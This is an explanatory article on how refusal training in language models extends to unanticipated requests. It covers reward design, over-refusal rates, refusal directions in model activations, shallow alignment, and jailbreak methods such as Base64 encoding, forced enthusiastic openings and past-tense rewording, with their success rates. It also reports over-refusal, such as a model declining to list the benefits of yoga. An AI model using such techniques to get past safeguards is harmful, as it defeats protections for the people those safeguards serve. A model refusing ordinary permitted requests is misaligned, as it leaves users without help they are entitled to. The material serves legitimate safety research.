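# How far refusal training extends to unanticipated and ambiguous requests

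## Refusal training and the requests it must extend to

Refusal training is the part of a chatbot's development in which it learns to decline harmful requests. The chatbot should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour, but still answer someone who asks which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. The large language model underneath the chatbot first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) explains that refusals come from this second stage. Refusal training concerns requests the model should not fulfil, which the paper distinguishes from requests it cannot fulfil, such as checking a calendar it has no access to.

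A developer can train a model on thousands of examples of requests to decline. Users then send requests that weren't among the examples, and the model has to handle those correctly too.

### From a written policy to a trained model

Refusal training starts with a safety policy, the developer's written account of what the model may and may not provide, usually divided into harm categories. The general principle in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public version of its rules for model behaviour, is that the model should do what users ask except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe-completion. A safe-completion is an answer that helps as far as the policy allows and withholds the hazardous detail.

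For example, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained chatbots at OpenAI on a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They split each area into categories and assigned a type of response to each category. A request for instructions in wrongdoing gets a "hard refusal", which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who talks of wanting to hurt themselves gets a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their distress but declines to describe methods. Each area also has a category of requests on the same subject that the model should answer, such as a request to summarise the history of a crime.

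Nobody has settled how many categories a policy needs. The lists that von Recum and colleagues survey include research datasets with 14, 45 and 66 harm categories. DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow had 23 more specific rules, including a catch-all for "other" harm. Some developers have relied less on lists. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judges responses against general principles and has to interpret words like "toxic" and "dangerous" for itself. Mu and colleagues object that this gives the AI a great deal of discretion to decide what is harmful, and they prefer detailed rules. But whoever writes detailed rules has to think of the cases they should cover.

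Next the developer collects requests for each category. Mu and colleagues gathered about 6,700 conversations with the help of a moderation model, a program that flags text on unsafe subjects. They used some 5,900 of these for training, with equal numbers of requests to refuse outright and requests to answer, plus about 500 that called for a soft refusal. The right response was open to dispute even at this stage. Human annotators and an automatic labeller each assigned a response type to every request, and the humans agreed with 85% of the cases the labeller marked as ones to answer. Academic training sets can be smaller. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, paired 800 illegal instructions with direct refusals and added 2,500 ordinary helpful exchanges. Their larger version had 5,000 illegal instructions and 30,000 helpful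 exchanges.

Training begins with fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model each request together with an ideal response and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that response more likely. Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to every request. For a request the model should refuse, these were one good refusal, two bad refusals (preachy or nonsensical) and one response containing the forbidden material. They fine-tuned the model only on the good refusal.

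Reinforcement learning comes second. Here the model writes its own responses, a scoring program grades them, and the training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. A score for helpfulness alone won't do. The human ratings behind the helpfulness score, in the set-up of Mu and colleagues, included no unsafe requests at all, so nothing in them taught the scorer to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The researchers therefore added a second term:

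$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here *p* is the request, *c* is the response and *R*<sub>rm</sub> is the helpfulness score. Most of the *φ*<sub>i</sub> are a second language model's answers, given as probabilities, to yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or complies. The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> determine how much each answer adds or subtracts. The researchers fitted the weights to the sets of four responses so that a better response would outscore a worse one by a clear margin. A statement of inability to help earns points when the policy calls for a refusal and loses points when it calls for an answer.

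Developers have since changed what they reward. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reason over the policy text before it replies, and safe-completion training grades the reply's safety instead of whether the model refused. But *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) still describes a written specification for each category, followed by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

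### Two ways to get it wrong

Through this training, the model learns a refusal boundary, which separates the requests it answers from those it declines. This boundary may differ from the one the policy's authors intended. Where it does, the model either declines a request they wanted it to answer or answers one they wanted it to decline.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
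| **It should have answered** | Correct answer | Over-refusal |
| **It should have declined** | Under-refusal | Correct refusal |

Each error has its own row, so each needs its own test. To measure over-refusal, a developer sends the model harmless requests and counts the refusals. To measure under-refusal, the developer sends harmful requests and counts the answers. Neither count means much alone. Given a hundred harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones, a model that refuses everything makes no under-refusals but gets every harmless request wrong. A model that answers everything makes the opposite errors. Pooling the two tests into one percentage doesn't help either, because the result depends on the mix of requests. If nine in ten are harmless, the model that answers everything is right 90% of the time.

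Mu and colleagues' first reinforcement learning run on human-labelled data produced a model that refused every harmless request in the test set and had a "perfect" safety score. They traced the fault to the human ratings. For requests that the model should answer, annotators had too rarely included a refusal among the responses they marked down, so the reward model's training data contained about three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The safety data made up only 1% of all the comparisons used to train the reward model. The researchers corrected the data by hand, adding a badly rated refusal for every request that the model should answer.

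Developers now routinely report both errors. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic gives a harmless response rate on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate on benign ones, both measured across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. It is a little more lenient than a count of refusals, because a model can also pass by steering the user toward something safe.

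The refusal boundary can also differ between users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model whose boundary OpenAI can make stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A stricter boundary reduces under-refusals but usually increases over-refusals, whereas better training would reduce both.

### Requests outside the training set

A model is trained on a finite set of requests but can receive an unlimited variety, so it has to respond to new ones by extrapolating from its training examples. Researchers call this generalisation, and they call a request that differs from the training examples in topic, wording or setting an out-of-distribution request. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover everything, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for reasons its developers did not intend.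 Such a model can go wrong when the situation changes.

Suppose a policy has a category for breaking into other people's devices, and the training set has two examples about locked phones. In one, a man asks how to get into his girlfriend's phone while she is asleep, and the ideal response is a refusal. In the other, a woman has forgotten the passcode to her own phone, and the ideal response is the manufacturer's reset procedure. A model that handles both correctly may have learned to refuse when the phone belongs to someone else, when the word "girlfriend" appears, or when the user mentions someone sleeping. All of these rules fit the two examples, but they lead to different responses on other requests. A new request can differ from the examples in four ways.

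One is unfamiliar wording. The man might ask his question in slang or in a language that hardly appears in the safety data, or he might ask for a scene in a novel where a character does what he has in mind. The policy still clearly covers his request, so the only uncertainty is whether the model will recognise that.

An unlisted harm is a different problem, because the request may be clear. Suppose a man has changed the passcode on his wife's phone and asks how to keep her from getting back in. The harm is that she can't reach her friends or call for help, but whoever wrote a category about break-ins was probably thinking of intruders. If the model refuses, it has applied something broader than that category, perhaps the idea of using a phone against its owner.

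Requests can also lack information about the user's purpose. A question about how to get into a locked phone without the passcode could come from the phone's owner, a son settling his dead father's affairs, or a thief. Yuan and colleagues give a similar request, how to retrieve access to an account, as an example of a dual-use request, one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. More training examples may help with odd wording or a neglected harm, but even including this exact phone question would help little, because the right response depends on whose phone it is, and that information isn't in the text. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

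The remaining difference is a new setting, which at present mostly means tools. If the model controls a computer with a phone plugged into it, the user may type only that they want the photos copied across. Any harm lies in the commands the model runs, so there is no how-to question to decline. The model may run a long series of commands, each of which might be harmless on another phone. Yet both training examples were about what to write in a chat window. OpenAI separately tests such "agentic" use with GPT-6 Astra, and grades the model's actions as well as its final reply.

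A single request can combine several of these differences. For example, an assistant with access to the phone might get a vague order in slang from someone whose relationship to the phone's owner it can't determine.

### Two claims about the gaps

People who discuss these gaps often say that safeguards cover only the harms someone anticipated. The training process makes this plausible, because the policy is a list, developers gather examples to match it, and the rewards are based on those examples. OpenAI itself compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. But a trained model can draw on more than its safety examples. Before post-training, it was trained on a great deal of text about, for instance, husbands who control their wives. To test the claim, researchers can find harms that appear in neither the policy nor the safety examples and see how the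 model responds. If the claim is right, the model should answer such requests about as readily as harmless ones. If it declines many of them, the claim is false as stated, though a weaker version could still be true, in which protection decreases the further a harm is from the listed ones.

The other claim is that more context makes refusals more reliable. The bare question about the locked phone could come from the son or the thief. An added sentence could distinguish them only if the model could trust it, because the thief can type the same sentence. Stated context is what users say about their identity, purpose or authority, which is easy to invent and which the model cannot check. Verified context is information that someone other than the user has confirmed, such as a phone company's record of who owns the handset. Evidence about how one kind of context affects refusals may not apply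 to the other.

Context makes refusals more reliable only if it reduces one of the errors in the table without increasing the other. Suppose users mention a dead father and the model starts answering more of them. Over-refusals fall, because some of those users really are grieving sons. But if thieves tell the same story and the model answers them too, under-refusals rise, and the added sentence has only shifted the boundary between the requests the model answers and those it refuses.

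## What a model learns when it learns to refuse

A model trained on the two locked-phone examples may have learned a rule about other people's phones, or only one about the word "girlfriend". To find out which, researchers can send it more requests, look at the numbers it computes before it replies, or change the training data and see how the refusals change.

### One direction for refusal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activation. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where one can still measure distances and directions.

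Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{a}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

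Here *H* is the set of harmful instructions, *S* is the set of harmless ones, and **a**(*x*) is the activation for instruction *x* at a chosen layer and token.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests are at (4, 1) and (6, 3), so their average is (5, 2). Two harmless requests are at (0, 1) and (2, 3), so their average is (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 0). The second number varies within each group but averages 2 in both, so it cancels, and **r** points along the first axis. A new request at (5, 9) has a second number unlike any of the four, but a model that refused based on position along **r** would still refuse it, because it lies as far along **r** as the average harmful request.

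Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the direction controls refusals. When they added **r** to the activations for harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that this could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. The result held for 13 open models, all now old, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

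This is somewhat encouraging for generalisation, because the models seemed to use the same refusal mechanism for fraud and explosives. If many harms lead to the same internal direction, a harm missing from the training data only has to push the activations the same way to trigger refusal. But the subtraction captures any difference between the two sets of instructions, so if the harmful ones contain more violent words, **r** will partly reflect those words. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm", "danger" or nothing with a simple name.

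A single direction is also too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests. Some requests concerned hate speech or crime, while others were too incomplete to answer or asked for things the model can't do. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, typical pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

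Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased its refusals. Adding a direction therefore shifts the refusal boundary without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What follows from a shared mechanism

If refusals of different harms rely on the same mechanisms in a model, changing one kind of refusal should affect the others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing in one domain and then measured refusals in seven. They did this once for cybersecurity and once for "safety", a broad category of prompts from four public benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in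 three of the seven domains.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 67 | 94 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B, cybersecurity refusals removed | 6 | 64 | 94.5 |
| Mistral-7B, safety refusals removed | 10 | 37 | 39.5 |
| Qwen-7B, original | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B, cybersecurity refusals removed | 10 | 91 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-7B, safety refusals removed | 13 | 18 | 62 |

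In Mistral, removing safety refusals cut refusals of biased requests by more than half, whereas removing cybersecurity refusals hardly affected them. Activations in an early layer showed a similar pattern before any of this training. In that layer, safety requests overlapped with requests from every other domain, while cybersecurity requests overlapped mainly with safety requests.

When Mushtaq and colleagues mixed in examples of refusals from the other domains, much of the loss disappeared, but not all. Bias refusals in Mistral, for example, recovered to 56.5%. The comparison between the two domains is also a little unfair for Qwen, because the safety run retrained the whole model and the cybersecurity run trained only a small add-on. The experiment shows that refusals can disappear together, but it doesn't prove that teaching a model to refuse one harm will teach it to refuse another.

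A shared mechanism is also a single point of failure. A system is fail-closed if it denies access after a partial fault, and fail-open if the fault lets people through. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that current refusals are fail-open. They examined six kinds of jailbreak (techniques for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse) and found that all six weakened the same refusal direction.

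Their remedy is to train a model over ten rounds to refuse in several independent ways. In each round, the researchers find a direction on which refusals currently depend, block it along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. The training set has 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, and the model must stay close to its original behaviour on the harmless ones.

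Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. In Llama-3-8B, blocking all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers instead blocked only the latest direction in each round of training, the model depended on all ten together, and blocking them all produced harmful answers 97% of the time.

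The method also made models refuse more harmless requests on average. Coalson and Hong tested this with 50 requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful. The original models answered an average of 92.4% of them, and the retrained models answered 79.6%. Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 46%, although Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly. General knowledge and conversation scores dropped a little. One attack still worked on Gemma-2-9B 21.5% of the time.

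The method also wasn't clearly more robust than its best rival, latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training achieved 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). The stronger argument for the new method is that its models answered more harmless requests, 88.5% against 77.6% over two test sets. All the attacks were disguised requests for familiar harms. Extra routes to a refusal help when something in the request triggers one of them, but they may do nothing for a harm that the model doesn't detect at all.

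### Recognising harm without refusing it

Whether a model registers harm is a separate question from whether it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the two at different tokens in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. It used the last token of the user's request and a slightly later one, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn.

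The researchers focused on the models' mistakes, because harm and refusal go together whenever a model behaves correctly. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. After the formatting markers, they grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse, regardless of the request's content.

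The wrongly refused requests tended to look harmless at first, and the error arose later. This suggests that the model was using more than a list of alarming words, because with only such a list, a harmless request alarming enough to be refused should have looked harmful from the start.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", although the same direction normally makes models refuse. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

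The second result is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that could appear in a refusal. A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting refusal wording.

So a model can recognise harm and still answer if the harm signal fails to reach the part of the computation that starts a refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, traced how this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are closely aligned around the twelfth layer but separate in the late layers. Different jailbreaks interfered with different signals:

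- Role-play left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Rewriting the request suppressed the harm signal.
- Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both.

Once the model began to write a harmful answer, the harm signal came back, though less strongly for the requests hidden in code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

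Chua and colleagues also trained the model so that the two signals would rise together on harmful requests. Attack success fell by a factor of 4.7, with a similar result for Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal did not increase. This suggests that many of the failures came from a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing. If the models had been unable to recognise the harm, strengthening the connection would have achieved little.

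Researchers disagree about how separate the harm and refusal signals are. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, at every layer of a multilingual model, the harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies a refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the signals as partially distinct. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which is mainly about models that use tools, reports that the harm and refusal directions are highly aligned, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 of the maximum attainable. Some of this disagreement may be due to where in the model each team measured, since results varied a lot between layers of a single Llama model.

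Training also matters. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In models with poor safety scores, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety scores, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

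The separation could also explain the spillover that Mushtaq and colleagues found. According to the summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harm directions vary by type of risk, but the refusal direction is much more consistent. Training that changes only how a model responds may therefore act on the refusal direction, which all the domains share.

### The first few words

Refusal training seems to affect the beginning of a reply far more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, which are the same models before post-training. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer, and moved through the answers one token at a time. At each position *k* they measured how much the two models' predictions differed:

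$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the instruction and *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*. This quantity is the KL divergence, which is zero if each possible next token has the same probability under both models. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

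Shallow training can look successful because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training reduces the first probability to 0, the product is 0, even if the second is still 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer in ordinary use, but training hasn't changed how it would continue that answer once it has begun.

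A model needs little more than the right opening words to refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its reply to begin with "I cannot" cut the figure to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. Pre-training on ordinary text had already taught the model how such sentences continue. The chat version almost never gave harmful replies by itself, but when its reply was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

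Qi and colleagues attribute models' failure to recover from a harmful opening to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why the learning signal should be weaker later in the reply. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, and once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the rest quite well. If it already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, that position's effect on the model's parameters is at most a constant times √ε. In their measurements the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the bound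 describes an idealised case, but the signal should still weaken.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points to another cause. Early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence the prediction of every later token.

Refusal training doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples of harmful replies that turn into refusals. When a reply began with 40 harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%, while its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training programme suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, with much of the gain coming well into the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the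 model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and the effect of training is spread over that assessment.

A shallow refusal could still rest on a good understanding of the request, because the model reads the whole request before it writes its first word. But that first reading has to be right. If odd wording hides the harm at first, the signal of harm can return later, as Chua and colleagues observed, but the model has had little training in using it to change a reply it has already begun.

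### Stock phrases and surface cues

If the opening words matter this much, the stock phrases in the training data may affect what the model learns to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a refusal into the statement, a formula such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. The ideal "hard refusals" that Mu and colleagues used at OpenAI consisted almost entirely of the statement.

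Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals. They then measured how often each model answered harmful questions and how often it answered harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the percentages answered for two of the models. Each cell has two numbers, from XSTest and then the similar OKTest for harmless questions, and from AdvBench and then MaliciousInstruct for harmful ones.

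| Refusals used in training | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 / 44 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 53 | 5 / 1 |
| Statement, then rationale | 39 / 41 | 2 / 2 | 49 / 55 | 1 / 0 |
| Rationale only | 71 / 60 | 2 / 6 | 75 / 77 | 4 / 6 |
| Rationale that names the request | 80 / 72 | 4 / 5 | 83 / 85 | 6 / 8 |

Leaving out the statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and using a rationale that named the requested action reduced it further. Under-refusal rose by a few percentage points, so some of the gain came from the models becoming more permissive, but the gain on harmless questions was several times larger than the loss on harmful ones. On four harder sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both parts.

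The researchers also used 79 XSTest questions to estimate which words in a request most influenced the start of Llama's reply. After training on rationales alone, the most influential words were ones that mattered to the meaning in 78 cases. After training on statements and rationales together, this was true in only 7. In 48 cases the most influential words were risky-sounding ones like "kill", and in the other 24 they were words with little meaning.

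A further experiment attached the statement only to training requests containing a particular word. The trained models became more likely to refuse harmless questions with that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was weaker for some other words, such as "money". The share of questions about money that were answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen, a difference of three questions out of 50.

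*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found apologies in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. Dropping the apology doesn't necessarily remove the problem. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, not many more than with an apology. With fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. Repetition seems to make the model rely more on surface cues, and a new stock opening might do the same.

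### A concept of harm, loosely connected to refusal

Refusal involves more than word-matching. Kim and Kim's models started from the same base model, yet some were much better than others at telling a request about a balloon from one about a house. They all saw the same harmful requests, so a longer list of harms can't explain the difference. Either the base model could already make the distinction, or the explanations helped it to do so. Zhao and colleagues' evidence from inside their models favours the first possibility, since the models often classified a request correctly and then gave the wrong kind of reply.

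However, the harm signal also depends partly on surface features. Chua and colleagues could suppress it by having a request rewritten without changing its harmful aim. They also derived it by comparing a standard set of harmful instructions with ordinary chat requests, and the two differ in style as well as in harmfulness. Nearly all of this work is on open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because researchers need access to the activations.

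On this evidence, whether a harm is on the developer's list matters less than the first common claim implies. A model may refuse a request for an unlisted harm if the request triggers the same internal signal as requests for listed harms. It may also answer a request for a harm that its developers repeatedly trained it to refuse, if the wording keeps that signal low or prevents it from triggering refusal.

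## Known harms asked about in unfamiliar wording

The policy covers the harm however a man asks how to get into his girlfriend's phone. He might write in Hausa, put the question into a simple code, or ask how jealous men got into phones ten years ago.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. Researchers still use both explanations. Developers replaced those models long ago, so the success rates are out of date, but the explanations don't depend on them.

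Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a user can write a request in which these aims conflict. For instance, the user can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse in ordinary text. With GPT-4, this method produced harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests. Changing the phrase to "Hello!" reduced the figure to 6%. Qi and colleagues later measured the same weakness in the first few tokens of a reply.

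Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pre-training includes a vast range of text, such as rare languages, computer formats and internet slang, and the model learns to read much of it. The safety data are far smaller. Mu and colleagues used about 6,400 conversations, and few people compiling such a set would think to include a request in Morse code. A model can therefore understand a request without having been trained to refuse anything like it.

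Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests in plain English and 34% of them in Base64. Claude v1.3 went from 0% to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but mostly because it couldn't read Base64, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models could make the problem worse, because models that can read more kinds of input need safety training that covers them.

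Their evidence is indirect, since they couldn't inspect the training data for GPT-4 or Claude. But they took the 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had certainly thought of these harms. For every request, at least one of 28 methods got a harmful answer from each model.

### The past-tense study

Putting a request in the past tense is less obviously strange than encoding it in Base64, and an ordinary user might do it by accident. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested this change on 100 harmful requests in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policy. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each request, so that a question about how to do something became a question about how people used to do it.

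They made up to 20 rewordings of each request, sent them to the model under test and had GPT-4 judge the replies. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the replies was unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
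|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

R2D2, an open model trained against machine-generated attacks, still answered nearly every request. The two o1 models, which reason before they answer, did little better than GPT-4o. Summaries of their reasoning show that they identified requests as possibly harmful, then often treated them as questions about history and answered anyway. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing it inside much smaller models. The o1 answers tended to be less specific, though, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion concede that many would be less useful to an attacker.

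For most models, the rewording almost always worked on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those contain more telltale words. It also sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why the future tense was less effective than the past tense. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about the past as history and questions about the future as planning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the models gave tense too much weight, because instructions that worked last year will usually work next year.

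### What twenty attempts measure

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o exaggerates the effect of the past tense, because it also includes the effect of trying repeatedly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem with a formula. If a request has a probability *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *K* attempts is

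$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A request that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent it 160 requests in their original wording, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per request. (Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which inflates both figures.)

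With a single rewording, the past-tense attack succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time, which is a fairer number to compare with 1% and still much higher. The 88% figure, reached over 20 attempts, is more relevant to a persistent attacker who can keep rewording a question and recognise a useful answer. Some requests were also much harder than others. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, practically all 100 requests would have succeeded within 20 attempts, but 12 did not.

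The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For GPT-4o, it was 65% with a Llama-3 70B judge and 73% with a simple rule-based judge. A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies at random, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on about a third of requests after 20 attempts at each.

### Adding the past tense to the training data

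Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these with varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Harmful answers to past-tense requests | Over-refusals |
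|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The smallest dose removed two-thirds of the harmful answers and added only three percentage points of over-refusal. Eliminating the rest required refusing more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers expect that more data would improve this trade-off. Better refusals might also help, because Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases make models rely more on surface cues.

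It is encouraging that the model learned to refuse past-tense versions of requests that weren't in its new training data. But the study didn't separately measure how often the model refused ordinary history questions, which a model seems most likely to refuse by mistake after being trained to refuse questions about the past.

### Newer models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most variations but were most vulnerable to rewording in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted this rewording better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were vulnerable to it much more consistently. OpenAI doesn't give a separate success rate for the past-tense variations. It also found that its automatic grader made many errors and was especially prone to misjudge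 Claude's replies.

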